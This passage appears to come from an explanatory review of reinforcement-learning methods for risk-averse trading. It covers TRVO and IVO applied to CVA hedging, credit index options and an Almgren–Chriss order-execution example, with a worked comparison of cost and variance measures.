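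The tests use simulated markets, and the example portfolio in the 2023 paper is a single foreign-exchange forward, an agreement to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date. In an earlier conference paper by the same authors, the agent recovers the analytical solution when there are no costs or jumps. With costs, it saves money without significantly increasing P&L volatility, and when the risks are correlated, it saves more by partly replacing expensive hedging instruments with cheaper ones. It departs most from the delta hedge when the counterparty is very likely to default, and it performs significantly better in that case. This last result is the most informative of the four because the agent couldn't succeed just by trading less and had to find a different kind of hedge.

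The market model in these tests can differ from the model used to value the CVA. This is realistic, since banks simplify their pricing of complex positions, but it weakens the argument for penalising per-step variance instead of return variance. If the valuations are systematically wrong, the P&L contains predictable gains or losses that persist from day to day, and per-step variance misses part of the variation in total P&L.

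*Reinforcement Learning for Credit Index Option Hedging* (Mandelli, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2023) applies TRVO to options on indices of credit default swaps. It includes a test on real market data and reports better results than the practitioners' delta hedge. For the stock-option study, the slides by Vittori and colleagues list a test on real data as future work.

Vittori co-wrote all of these financial studies, with overlapping groups of co-authors. Everyone who worked on the 2023 CVA paper or the 2026 order-execution paper lists an affiliation with Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, in departments such as systematic trading and CVA management. They know what a trading desk needs, which makes their choice of risk measure more credible. But the studies don't report results from live trading, and replication by a group that didn't help develop the method would be stronger evidence.

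### Selling a million shares in five days

Order execution is the task of buying or selling more of an asset than the market can absorb at once. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly exposes the trader to market movements for longer. Almgren and Chriss proposed a simple model of this trade-off in 2000. Cacciamani and colleagues use the model with its original parameters to compare TRVO with IVO, their algorithm for inhomogeneous reward volatility, which measures each reward against the mean for its own time step.

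The trader has to sell 1,000,000 shares in five days, with one trade a day. The price starts at $50 and moves at random with a standard deviation of $0.95 a day. Each share sells below the market price by $0.0625 plus $0.25 for every 100,000 shares in the trade. Each trade also permanently lowers the market price by $0.025 per 100,000 shares. The reward is the daily change in the trader's cash plus the market value of the remaining shares.

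TRVO never sold everything at once, even with very high risk aversion. Cacciamani and colleagues explain that an immediate sale concentrates the whole loss in the first step, which makes the rewards very uneven. The table uses the parameters to illustrate the size of this effect. It compares an immediate sale with five equal trades, assuming that each trade takes place before that day's price movement. Costs are in millions of dollars and variances in squared millions. I is the per-step variance around a separate mean for each day, and T = 5.

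| Schedule | Expected cost | Var(G) | T × I | T × Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at once | 2.56 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Five equal trades | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An immediate sale is expensive, but its cost is certain. No value of λ makes it the best policy under the mean-volatility objective, because it has a higher cost than five equal trades and almost five times the per-step variance. Raising λ only widens the advantage of the five trades, even though they carry market risk. The immediate sale's per-step variance of 5.25 comes entirely from the difference between the planned loss on the first day and the planned zeros on the other four.

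Inhomogeneous volatility does not penalise the planned loss. An immediate sale then beats five equal trades once the coefficient on T × I exceeds about 1.8 per million dollars (the extra cost of $1.90 million divided by 1.08). Intermediate schedules, which sell most of the shares early, can be better than both.

In IVO's results, a risk-neutral agent sells equal amounts each day, more risk-averse agents sell more of their shares early, and an extremely risk-averse agent sells everything in one step. Cacciamani and colleagues note that the Almgren–Chriss solution behaves in the same way qualitatively. They show the shapes of the selling schedules but don't report how close the schedules come to the exact solution in cost or risk.

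The agents sold nearly the same amounts on every test path, so their schedules were practically fixed in advance. For a fixed schedule, the daily surprises come only from independent price movements, and T × I equals the return variance exactly, as in the table. In this task, the new measure therefore gives the same ranking as return variance. The experiment shows that using a separate mean for each day removes the fault in the older penalty, but not whether a trader would be better off with the new measure than with return variance. Testing that would require a task in which surprises on different days are correlated.
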